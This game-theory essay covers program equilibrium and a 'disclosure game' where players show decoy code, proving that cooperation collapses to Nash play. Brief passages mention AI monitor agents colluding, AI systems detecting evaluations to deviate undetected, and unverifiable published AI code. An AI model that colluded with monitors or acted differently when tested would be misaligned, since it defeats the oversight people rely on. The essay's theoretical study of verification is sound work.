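# Program games when the code shown may not be the code that runs

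## What is a program game, and what does it assume about the code?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' code and then makes the player's moves. Game theorists care about this because it changes what self-interested players can achieve in a single encounter. Two players who would betray each other if they chose their own moves can submit programs that cooperate, and neither can do better by submitting a different one. R. P. McAfee worked this out in an unpublished 1984 article, and Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tennenholtz (2004) supplied the name and the general theorem in *Program Equilibrium*.

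All of this work assumes that the code a program reads is the code that will make the other player's move. The assumption is easy to miss because most authors build it into the definition of the game and never mention it again.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure in 1950, during the RAND Corporation's research on game theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). In the table, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

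| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation (here 3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting alone (4) and S for cooperating alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes a version with these payoffs, in which each player can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to a stranger whose welfare it does not care about.

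Defection *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A defector gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 by defecting. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each. The players play the one-shot game only once, so they also can't punish a defector in a later round.

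### Playing through programs

Now take the Prisoner's Dilemma, or any other game, as the *base game*, and let players choose programs for it. Write $p_1(p_2)$ for the move that player 1's program makes after reading player 2's program, and $u_1$ for player 1's payoff in the base game. Player 1's payoff in the program game is then

$$u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

and player 2's has the same form. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

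Program games depend on the programs being able to read each other's code. Oesterheld points out that if they could not, a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates would be a roundabout way of cooperating, and defection would dominate as before. Programs must also finish running. Howard first considers a program that simulates its opponent and then picks the best reply, but two such programs would compute forever, each simulating the other, so he imposes a time limit. Tennenholtz ensures that programs finish by using a programming language without loops.

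The very short program that established the field cooperates if the code it reads is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Howard called it MIRROR. Its current name, CliqueBot, comes from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, who chose it because the program cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

A program can compare another program's text with its own by containing a full description of itself, but that description would seem to need another description inside it, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the instructions twice, once as instructions and once inside quotation marks. The program checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. He prints a working 37-line version in BASIC. Tennenholtz's language doesn't need this technique,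 because a program can refer to both submitted files by name and test whether they are equal.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 1 instead submits a program that always defects, hoping for the 4 that a lone defector earns, player 2's CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 3. No other program would do better, because any difference in the text makes CliqueBot defect, and against a defecting opponent player 1 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

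Player 1 can still defect, but not against a cooperator, because the edit that makes its program defect is visible to player 2's program. Player 1 can therefore no longer get the payoff of 4 that made defecting tempting.

Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. Each MIRROR loses nothing against the defectors and gains by cooperating with the other four copies. With Howard's payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection), each MIRROR scores 13 points and each defector 9. With the payoffs in the table above, the scores would be 17 and 9.

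Readable code adds equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. For any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises, if each player submits a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium move, those programs form a program equilibrium.

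### How much can program equilibria achieve?

Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs achievable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are *feasible* and *individually rational*. This is the folk theorem for program games, named after similar results about repeated games.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomised ones, produces it. It is individually rational if every player gets at least its *threat point*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it makes its best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 can hurt player 1 most by defecting. Player 1's best reply is also to defect, which gives it a payoff of 1. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each player's threat point is 1.

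Program equilibria need not be fair. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 3.5. Because both averages exceed 1, some program equilibrium produces them.

The proof generalises CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the target outcome and the strategies the others would use to hold that player to its threat point. The program compares the submitted texts. If all match, it plays the agreed part. If one player's text differs, the others' programs punish that player, who then gets no more than its threat point and so doesn't gain by deviating. Conversely, a player in a two-player game can always submit a fixed, possibly randomised, strategy that secures its threat point whatever the opponent's program does, so no equilibrium can give it less. Comparing texts allows players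 to punish a deviation within a single round, whereas in a repeated game the punishment comes in later rounds.

In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that require two players to coordinate their randomness. Their example is a market that pays 10 to a firm that enters alone, 1 to each firm if both enter, and nothing to a firm that stays out. If the firms randomise separately and enter with the same probability, each can average at most about 2.78, while a shared lottery over who enters gives each an average of 5. The extension makes no difference for the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so players who randomise separately can already reach every weighted average of the four cells' payoffs.

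CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so one extra space, or "defect if different" in place of "cooperate if equal", makes two programs written to cooperate defect against each other. Later work has found two ways around this. The first is for a program to search for a proof about its opponent. FairBot, from LaVictoire and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The FairBots' mutual cooperation is such a statement, so both find a proof of it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove the same for programs that search only up to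 a fixed proof length, and report that about 95% of the computer scientists in their audiences guessed the opposite. The second way is simulation. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The small probability stops the chain of simulations from running forever. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer emphasise in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, simulation-based programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so an extra space makes no difference.

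These programs cooperate with a much wider range of code than CliqueBot does, but they depend just as much on being given the code that will run. A proof or simulation of how some text would behave applies only to that text.

### Who guarantees that the code is genuine?

In the payoff formula above, $p_2$ appears first as the text that player 1's program reads and then as the program that makes player 2's move. The argument for cooperation requires these to be the same, since otherwise player 2 could change the program that runs without changing the text. The founding papers differ in what they offer to ensure that the two match.

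In Tennenholtz's model, players give their programs to a shared computer, which both compares the programs as files and runs them as instructions. He takes this double role from John von Neumann's account of how a computer stores programs, and he remarks that one may view the computer as a mediator. As long as players trust the computer, no player can have it compare one file and run another. Tennenholtz claims less about whether a program's output becomes the player's actual move. He writes that the computer runs the programs that determine which strategies the players choose, but need not have the authority to execute those strategies. Models of this kind usually assume that players carry out what their programs have chosen, and the shared computer does not enforce this.

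For Kalai and colleagues, in a working paper of April 2007, the guarantee is a commitment device. (The same four authors published a folk theorem for commitments in 2010.) A device is anything that selects its owner's move in response to the device the other player has chosen. Their examples include an agent with irreversible instructions, a published promise to match any competitor's price, and a contract. In their divorce example, each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is the best choice for both. The example works because the lawyers know each other's types and because a client, having hired a lawyer, leaves the move to that lawyer. If the client could give new instructions later, the game would be different.

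Players in this model may also decline to commit, but an uncommitted player cannot pass for a committed one. The other side's device can detect that a player has not committed, though not which move that player will make. So the guarantee covers both the existence and the content of a commitment. Kalai and colleagues ask what devices that are "not fully observable" could achieve, but leave the question for further work.

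The remaining papers stipulate that the code shown is the code that runs. Players in Howard's tournament are "given as data the computer program of their opponent", and only the rules of the imaginary event make that data correct. McAfee's version, according to LaVictoire and colleagues, is a formula in the language of recursion theory that cooperates with copies of itself and with no other program. On that description, McAfee's paper also stipulates the guarantee, since the players are defined as algorithms with access to one another's source code.

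Critch and colleagues make the stipulation unusually easy to see because they write their agents in Python. Each agent is a function with a piece of text attached, called its source, and a single line of code computes the outcome of a game by giving each function the *text* attached to the other. They state that this text will always be a valid copy of the agent's code, and their theorems depend on this, but Python does not enforce it. Anyone could write a function that always defects and attach to it the text of a function that always cooperates, and the line that computes the outcome would still run without an error.

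When they apply their result to human institutions, they replace the stipulation with a procedure that people could carry out. They imagine two institutions thoroughly inspecting each other's policies, culture and personnel, and attaching the records to a "cooperative affidavit". This still assumes that the inspectors saw the policies each institution will act on, and not a set prepared for visitors.

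Howard came nearest to naming the problem in a passage on biology. Evolutionary biologists have considered a gene that gives its bearers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Howard points out that mutants could exploit this by growing the beard without being altruistic. He says his own model avoids the problem because its label "is the gene itself". In other words, he assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. That assumption is reasonable in an imaginary tournament, but if an opponent can choose what code to show, that code is only a label, like the green beard.

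Recent work by Duclaux and colleagues relaxes full transparency, which they call "a strong descriptive assumption". Their model gives each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution puts all its probability on the true program, the model reduces to the ordinary program game. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent's program is, each player in effect just picks a move in the base game. Between these extremes, a program may learn, for example, only which family of models its opponent belongs to. In every case, the opponent's actual program determines this information through a rule that the players do not control. A player who could choose what its opponent sees would break that rule, which is a different problem from having only partial information.

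Little has been written about how a player might gain evidence that it holds the other player's true code. This gap matters most when program games are meant to describe something real. Oesterheld calls them a quite literal model of how AI systems from different owners could interact, and gives the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the system that decides its donations. A donor who reads the code learns what the published program would do, but needs some further reason to believe that the charity uses it. Handing over a complete copy for inspection does not help by itself, because the copy could be doctored. A third party whom both sides trust could vouch for the code, as Tennenholtz's computer in effect does, but the players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma have no such party.

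### Displayed programs and running programs

Studying the problem exactly requires separate names for two things that the program game treats as one. A player's *displayed program* is the code it shows to the other players, and its *running program* is the code that chooses its move. A *decoy* is a displayed program that differs from the running program. For example, a player uses a decoy if it displays CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects. Against a player that both displays and runs CliqueBot, it earns 4, a payoff that the original argument had ruled out.

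In the *disclosure game* each player freely chooses both programs, and the others see only the displayed one. If player $i$ displays $q_i$ and runs $p_i$, player 1's payoff becomes

$$u_1\big(p_1(q_2),\; p_2(q_1)\big).$$

The ordinary program game is the special case in which every player must run the code they show, so $q_i = p_i$. Without that requirement, players revert from conditional cooperation to ordinary Nash play.

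A player chooses its running program together with its display and cannot replace it after the display is made. This rule barely limits a deceiver, because the running program still reads the other side's display before it moves. A player who would like to wait, look at the opponent's code and then decide can write that plan into the running program in advance. The rule only ensures that it is already settled, at the time of display, whether the code shown is the code that will run.

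A displayed program in this game is *cheap talk*, the game theorist's term for a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, doesn't bind its sender and can't be verified. A player can show any program and run another, and the reader has no test that would tell a decoy from the real thing. Tennenholtz presented program equilibrium as a way to give the sentence "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" a rigorous meaning. CliqueBot's text still has that meaning in the disclosure game, but showing it commits a player to no more than saying the sentence would.

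## Why does conditional cooperation fall back to ordinary Nash play?

In the disclosure game, each player $i$ chooses a program $p_i$ to run and a program $q_i$ to display, without knowing what the other has chosen. Player 1 then plays $p_1(q_2)$ and player 2 plays $p_2(q_1)$.

Of player 1's two programs, player 2's program reads only the displayed one, $q_1$. Player 1's move comes from $p_1$, the one that runs. So either player can change its own move without changing the other's response.

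### CliqueBot as a decoy

Two players who both display and run CliqueBot get 3 each. If player 1 still displays CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 can do the same, and if both display CliqueBot but always defect, each gets 1.

As long as both displays stay the same, each player has only to decide which program to run:

| | Player 2 runs CliqueBot | Player 2 always defects |
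|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 runs CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 always defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with "run the code I displayed" in place of cooperation. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium of the full disclosure game, in which players may change their displays too. The opponent in that cell defects whatever it reads, so no new display can earn a player more than 1.

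A cleverer program than CliqueBot doesn't help, because FairBot's proofs and a simulator's predictions are also only about the displayed text. A player can't fix this by adding a statement that the displayed program is the one that will run, along with records that seem to confirm it, because these are also displayed text and a player with a decoy can add them too.

### The general result when nobody randomises

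The collapse extends beyond CliqueBot and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The short proof below is derived from the definitions rather than taken from a published paper, although Duclaux and colleagues prove a result closely related to its first half in a different model.

Take any two-player base game, and suppose the players are at an equilibrium of the disclosure game in which neither of them randomises. Call the resulting moves $a_1 = p_1(q_2)$ and $a_2 = p_2(q_1)$. Player 1 could have kept its display $q_1$ and run a program that always plays some other move $x$. Player 2's program would still have read $q_1$ and would still have played $a_2$, so player 1 would have received $u_1(x, a_2)$. At an equilibrium this can't be an improvement, so

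$$u_1(a_1, a_2) \ge u_1(x, a_2) \quad \text{for every move } x.$$

The same argument applies to player 2. Together, the two conditions mean that neither player could gain by changing only its own move, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, if $(a_1, a_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player can run a program that always plays its part, whatever code it displays. Neither player's display affects the other's move, and neither gains by changing its own move, so this is an equilibrium of the disclosure game. Without randomising, the players can therefore reach exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The same argument works with more than two players, because every opponent still reads the deviator's unchanged display.

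In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out every outcome that the folk theorem allowed in the ordinary program game except mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

Harsher punishments make no difference, because the folk theorem's programs punish a change in the text a player shows. A player who deviates in the disclosure game has no reason to change that text, so the punishment is never triggered.

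### What if the players randomise?

Randomizing the display doesn't prevent this deception. Player 1's running program reads the display before moving, so player 1 can prepare a separate response to each possible display without knowing in advance which one it will face.

Suppose each player draws its displayed and running programs at random, independently of the other player. Take a pair of displays, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that occurs with positive probability, and let $\alpha_i$ be player $i$'s probability distribution over moves when this pair occurs. Because the players randomise independently, their moves are independent given both displays, so $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$ is an ordinary pair of mixed strategies in the base game.

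In equilibrium this pair must be a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Suppose it isn't, because player 1 would do better against $\alpha_2$ with some move $x$. Player 1 can then go on drawing its programs as before, with one alteration. Whenever it draws the display $q_1$, it adds an exception to its running program: on reading $q_2$, play $x$. Player 2 sees each display as often as before, so its behaviour stays the same. Player 1's behaviour also stays the same after every other pair of displays. Its average payoff therefore rises by

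$$\Pr(q_1)\,\Pr(q_2)\,\big[u_1(x, \alpha_2) - u_1(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)\big],$$

which is positive. The original choices were therefore not an equilibrium.

So after every pair of displays that actually occurs, the players play some Nash equilibrium of the base game. Their overall payoffs are therefore a weighted average of Nash payoffs, that is, a point in the *convex hull* of the set of Nash payoffs. If the base game has several Nash equilibria, different displays can lead to different ones, so the players can use the displays to choose among them jointly at random. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, so randomising still leaves each player with a payoff of 1.

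The random case requires more of the programming language than the fixed case did. A player must be able to change how its running program responds to one display without changing how it responds to the others. Any ordinary language allows this with one extra "if" statement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player only needs to be able to run "always defect" behind any display, since that beats every program that sometimes cooperates.

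An artificial example shows what can happen without this freedom. Suppose displays are red, blue or grey. A program with a red or blue display must cooperate with exactly one of those two colours and defect against the other, but it may do either against grey. Programs that always defect or always cooperate can only have grey displays. Each player tosses one coin to choose a red or blue display and another to choose which of those two colours to cooperate with, and both players defect against grey. Each then cooperates half the time, independently of the other, and gets an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.

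Neither player can average more than 2, so this is an equilibrium, even though the base game's only Nash equilibrium gives each player 1. A player that shows red or blue meets each colour half the time and must cooperate with one of them, so it averages 2. A player that shows grey can defect every time, but its opponent will also defect, so it gets 1. If a player could show red while running "always defect", it would average 2.5, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

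### Transparency maps and undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues ask more broadly how much programs must learn about each other before the program game differs from the base game at all. They imagine a designer who sets the *transparency map*, their term for the fixed rule that determines what each program learns. The designer may want the opposite of what the players want. The paper's motivating case is AI agents that are supposed to check on one another, where mutual cooperation would mean collusion.

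Both players choose a program from a finite set $\Sigma$ and have the same set of moves $A$. Player $i$'s map $\tau_i$ takes each program the opponent might submit to a belief, a probability distribution over $\Sigma$. Player $i$'s program receives this belief instead of the opponent's code. If the players submit $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, then $\pi_1$ runs on $\tau_1(\pi_2)$ and $\pi_2$ runs on $\tau_2(\pi_1)$.

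A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its move without changing what its opponent's program learns. The exact definition runs as follows for player 1. For every program $\pi$ that player 1 might submit, every belief $\mu$ that its program might receive and every move $x$, some program $\rho$ in $\Sigma$ must satisfy two conditions:

- $\tau_2(\rho) = \tau_2(\pi)$, so player 2's program learns the same thing from either one;
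- $\rho$ plays $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

By Theorem 2.11 of the paper, if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the proof, player 1 starts in a program equilibrium and switches to a program $\rho$ that makes a best reply to player 2's move. Player 2's program receives the same information as before and makes the same move, so player 1 would gain unless it was already making a best reply. The argument treats each player separately, so it applies to a player with undetectable deviations even when its opponent has none.

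Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium under any transparency map, for the same reason as in the ordinary program game.

The disclosure game fits this model, even though its players choose what to show, if each player submits a pair consisting of the displayed program and the program that runs. The fixed rule is then to reveal the displayed program, and a player can always change the running program while keeping the display the same. The theorem therefore covers the collapse to ordinary Nash play when nobody randomises, at least for finite sets of programs.

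It does not cover randomised play. The definition requires only that $\rho$ make the right move on one particular belief, and $\rho$ may do anything on the others. This is harmless without randomisation, because each program receives only one belief. The coloured displays show what can go wrong when there are several. A player with a red display can arrange to defect against red, or to defect against blue, without changing what its opponent sees. It therefore has undetectable deviations in the paper's sense, but it can't make both changes at once, and partial cooperation survives.

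#### Why readable code escapes the theorem

Duclaux and colleagues give a simple counting test for undetectable deviations. Sort the programs into groups that the opponent can't tell apart. To have undetectable deviations, a player must be able to find every possible move within a group, so each group needs at least as many programs as there are moves. If $|\tau_2(\Sigma)|$ is the number of groups that player 2 can distinguish, then player 1 can have undetectable deviations only if

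$$|\tau_2(\Sigma)| \cdot |A| \le |\Sigma|.$$

With eight programs and two moves, for instance, the theorem requires that the opponent can distinguish at most four groups of programs. Under full transparency it can distinguish all eight, so the condition fails, because 8 × 2 is greater than 8. Each group then holds a single program, and a player can't switch programs without its opponent noticing. This is why the theorem doesn't rule out CliqueBot's cooperation in the ordinary program game.

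A game can pass the counting test even if players cannot deviate undetected. Suppose there are four programs, two that always cooperate and two that always defect, and the opponent learns only which kind it faces. The inequality holds, since 2 × 2 = 4, but no player can switch from cooperating to defecting unnoticed.

Whether the information reveals behaviour matters more than the sizes of the groups. The paper compares its theorem with Holmström's informativeness principle from contract theory, which holds that an extra signal improves the best contract between an employer and a worker only if it reveals something about the worker's actions that the results don't already show. Similarly, a player might learn its opponent's programming language, the length of its code and the name of its author, and still be unable to reward or punish what the code does. In the disclosure game, a player can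 change its move without changing any line of its display, even if the display runs to thousands of lines.

Testing raises the same difficulty. If a player sees how its opponent's program behaves only on a set of test inputs, the opponent can deviate undetected on any other input. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters such deviation only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test, and they connect this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

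### Secret contracts with agents

Economists have a parallel result about players who hire someone else to play for them. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of gaining from a commitment device, such as an agent with fixed instructions, to Thomas Schelling. When everyone knows the contracts, agents can achieve a great deal. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium when agents play on the players' behalf. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats a player would be unwilling to carry out.)

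Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that when employers hire agents to play for them under contracts that outsiders can't see, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the employers had played for themselves. This holds if two conditions are common knowledge. The first is that some contract solves the usual problems between an employer and an agent, such as getting the agent to make an effort. The second is that the employer and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

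A secret contract is much like a running program whose code the other player never sees. An employer that would gain by instructing its agent differently can do so, and the rival never sees the contract, so it can't respond to the change.

Katz also thinks that his two conditions will typically fail, and that secret contracts can then commit a player as a side effect. A clause that an employer writes only to motivate its agent or to share risk may also change how the agent plays against others. Suppose a firm can get its salespeople to work only by paying them for every unit sold. Competitors who have never seen the contract can still infer that the salespeople will cut prices to make a sale. They also have reason to believe the clause is still there, because the firm would lose the salespeople's effort by removing it. A player in the disclosure game has no such reason to keep its displayed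 program running, because it can replace that program without losing anything.

#### When the rival can see that there is an agent

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) considers a rival who can see whether it faces an agent but not the terms of the agent's contract. In the paper's introductory example, a bargaining game, a proposer makes either a low offer, worth 5 to itself and 1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth 1 to itself and 5 to the responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for itself will accept 1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

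Now suppose the responder may hire an agent, at a total cost of less than 4. A tough contract pays the agent only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays it for accepting either. A proposer that meets an agent will make the high offer if it thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 4/5, since a low offer then earns it at most 5 × 1/5 = 1 on average. In one kind of equilibrium, the responder hires an agent, usually on a tough contract, and receives the high offer.

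In another kind of equilibrium, the responder hires no agent and gets the low offer, because the proposer would suspect any agent of having a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok find this suspicion unreasonable. A responder never pays for an agent and then gives it a weak contract in any equilibrium with pure strategies, so a proposer who sees an agent should expect a tough contract. They show that, under a refinement that rules out such suspicions, hiring is the only equilibrium outcome in a large class of sequential games if it is cheap enough.

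Nobody can read the contract, yet it changes the result. This doesn't contradict the collapse, because the high offer, followed by acceptance, was already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original bargaining game. That equilibrium relied on a threat to refuse the low offer, which a responder playing for itself would not want to carry out. Hiring an agent makes the threat believable and moves the players from one Nash outcome to another. The tough contract also costs no more than the weak one when the proposer makes the high offer, because the agent then accepts and receives the same pay under either. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no second Nash outcome to move to, and cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1. The bargaining result assumes that the responder and its agent can't renegotiate once the game has begun.

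In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe further situations in which unseen delegation helps, even though the players could have played for themselves. Whether it helps depends on whether employers give their agents incentives or direct instructions, whether the interaction can repeat, and how likely the rival is to observe the delegation. In the disclosure game, by contrast, players play only once and never see each other's running programs.

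People may also fail to draw the inference that Koçkesen and Ok recommend. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested a simple version of the bargaining game experimentally and found that unobserved delegation reduced the responder's share. Proposers expected the responder's agent to be more willing to accept tough offers, an expectation that Koçkesen and Ok's refinement rules out. This is some evidence that an unseen contract works as a commitment only if the other side draws the right inference about it.

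#### Public contracts that the parties can secretly rewrite

The closest analogue to a decoy program in this literature is a contract that a player announces publicly and then renegotiates in secret. The announced contract corresponds to the displayed program, and the renegotiated one to the running program. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two employers who announce contracts with their agents and can always rewrite them privately. Announcements can still have some commitment value in this model, depending on how each agent's best action responds to the other's action and on how a rival's action directly affects an employer's welfare.

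In the model of Caillaud and colleagues, however, employers know less than their agents, because each agent has private information about its own characteristics. An employer therefore can't just install the behaviour it wants. A player in the disclosure game has full control because it writes the program that runs, and the collapse proof uses that control at every step. The model is therefore better read as showing where the proof doesn't apply than as a counterexample to it. If players only partly control what acts for them, a public announcement may have value even when they can secretly revise it.

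### Why an expected decoy fools nobody

An honest player is fooled by false code in the first deviation, where player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0, but not in equilibrium. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) makes this difference clear by separating lying from deception.

For Sobel, a lie is a statement whose accepted meaning is false, as far as the speaker knows. How the listener reacts plays no part in the definition. Deception, by contrast, depends on the listener's beliefs. A message deceives if the speaker could have sent another message that would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth. To make this exact, let $\theta$ be the true state of affairs and let $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ be the listener's beliefs after hearing the message $m$. Then $m$ is deceptive if there is another message $n$, after which the listener gives the truth some positive probability, such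 that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = \lambda\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho,$$

where $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\rho$ is a belief that gives the truth no probability at all. In other words, the beliefs after $m$ are the better beliefs diluted with something entirely wrong.

So a listener whose beliefs don't depend on the message can't be deceived by it, and people can lie without deceiving anyone. Sobel's example is "puffery", such as inflated claims in letters of recommendation that every reader expects and discounts.

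If the accepted meaning of a display is "this is the code that will choose my move", every decoy is a lie. Whether it also deceives depends on the reader. A player that runs CliqueBot takes every display literally, which makes it *credulous* in Sobel's terms. A credulous listener who hears a lie assigns zero probability to the truth. Such a player is therefore deceived, and is worse off, when its opponent displays CliqueBot and defects.

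In equilibrium, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma knows that the other will defect, whatever code the other displays. Reading CliqueBot's code doesn't change that expectation, which is already correct. So even if both players display CliqueBot and run something else, neither is deceived about the other's move.

Sobel reaches the same conclusion about a game that Vincent Crawford studied, in which two players have directly opposed interests. Before they move, one player announces which of two moves it intends to make. In the Nash equilibrium the announcement carries no information, and Sobel classifies the result as lying without deception. Crawford's analysis adds some players who always tell the truth and some who believe whatever they hear. Lies then deceive some listeners, who do worse as a result.

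Decoys can hurt both players even when they deceive no one. In Sobel's standard communication games, the ability to lie hurts the speaker as well as the listener, because the speaker would do better on average if the listener knew the truth. Similarly, two players who can use decoys in the disclosure game get 1 each, even though both read the situation correctly, when they might have reached 3 each without decoys.

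Sobel allows for deception in equilibrium when the speaker knows something that varies from case to case. Suppose a speaker always says B when the state is 1, and sometimes says B when the state is 0. When the state is 0, a listener who hears B can work out the odds perfectly and still end up further from the truth than if the speaker had said A. The Prisoner's Dilemma version of the disclosure game has no such hidden fact, because every player can use a decoy and every player knows it. If some players had to run the code they displayed, and nobody could tell which ones, a decoy could deceive a perfectly rational reader.

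## What can unverified code still achieve?

Because players return to Nash play, displayed code is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one Nash equilibrium. Many other games have several equilibria, and there displayed code can still affect which one the players reach.

### Choosing an equilibrium in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each go after either a stag, which they can catch only together, or rabbits, which each can catch alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann used these payoffs:

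| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both players hunt stag, neither wants to switch, because a player who switched to rabbits would get 8 instead of 9. If both hunt rabbits, neither wants to switch alone, because a lone stag hunter gets 0 instead of 7. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Both players prefer the first, but hunting stag is risky. If the other player hunts stag with probability $p$, a player gets $9p$ on average from hunting stag and $8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p$ from hunting rabbits, so stag is worth choosing only if $p$ is at least 7/8.

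Now suppose the players choose programs. Let StagBot be the program that hunts stag if the display it reads is identical to its own text, and otherwise hunts rabbits. If both players display and run StagBot, each gets 9. A player who keeps that display but runs "always hunt rabbits" gets 8. A player who changes its display gets at most 7, because the other player's StagBot then hunts rabbits. Both players displaying and running StagBot is therefore an equilibrium of the disclosure game, even though neither can verify what the other runs. Using StagBot as a decoy loses a player 1, whereas using CliqueBot as a decoy gains 1.

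StagBot also makes hunting stag less risky. A player who always hunts stag gets 0 against anyone who hunts rabbits, while a player running StagBot gets 0 only against someone who displays StagBot but hunts rabbits anyway. Against rabbit hunters who display anything else, StagBot hunts rabbits too and gets 7. Running StagBot is therefore worthwhile if at least 7/8 of the players who display it also run it, however many others openly hunt rabbits.

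Displaying code doesn't remove the worse equilibrium, in which both players hunt rabbits whatever they read. Game theorists call an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages a *babbling* equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find babbling implausible when players share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of a message and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. Code has a more definite meaning than most sentences, since any reader can work out what it would do, so the remaining doubt is whether the other player has a reason to run something else.

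### When is a display believable?

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a message about the speaker's own plans. The message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In their example, Susan wants to eat with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would have no reason to name that restaurant. Her message passes both tests, and Farrell and Rabin consider such messages highly credible.

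The same tests apply to displayed programs. The table gives a player's payoff when it displays CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma or StagBot in the stag hunt. The reader cooperates or hunts stag if it believes the display, and defects or hunts rabbits if it doesn't.

| Display | Runs it, reader believes | Runs a decoy, reader believes | Runs a decoy, reader doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
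| StagBot | 9 | 8 | 7 |

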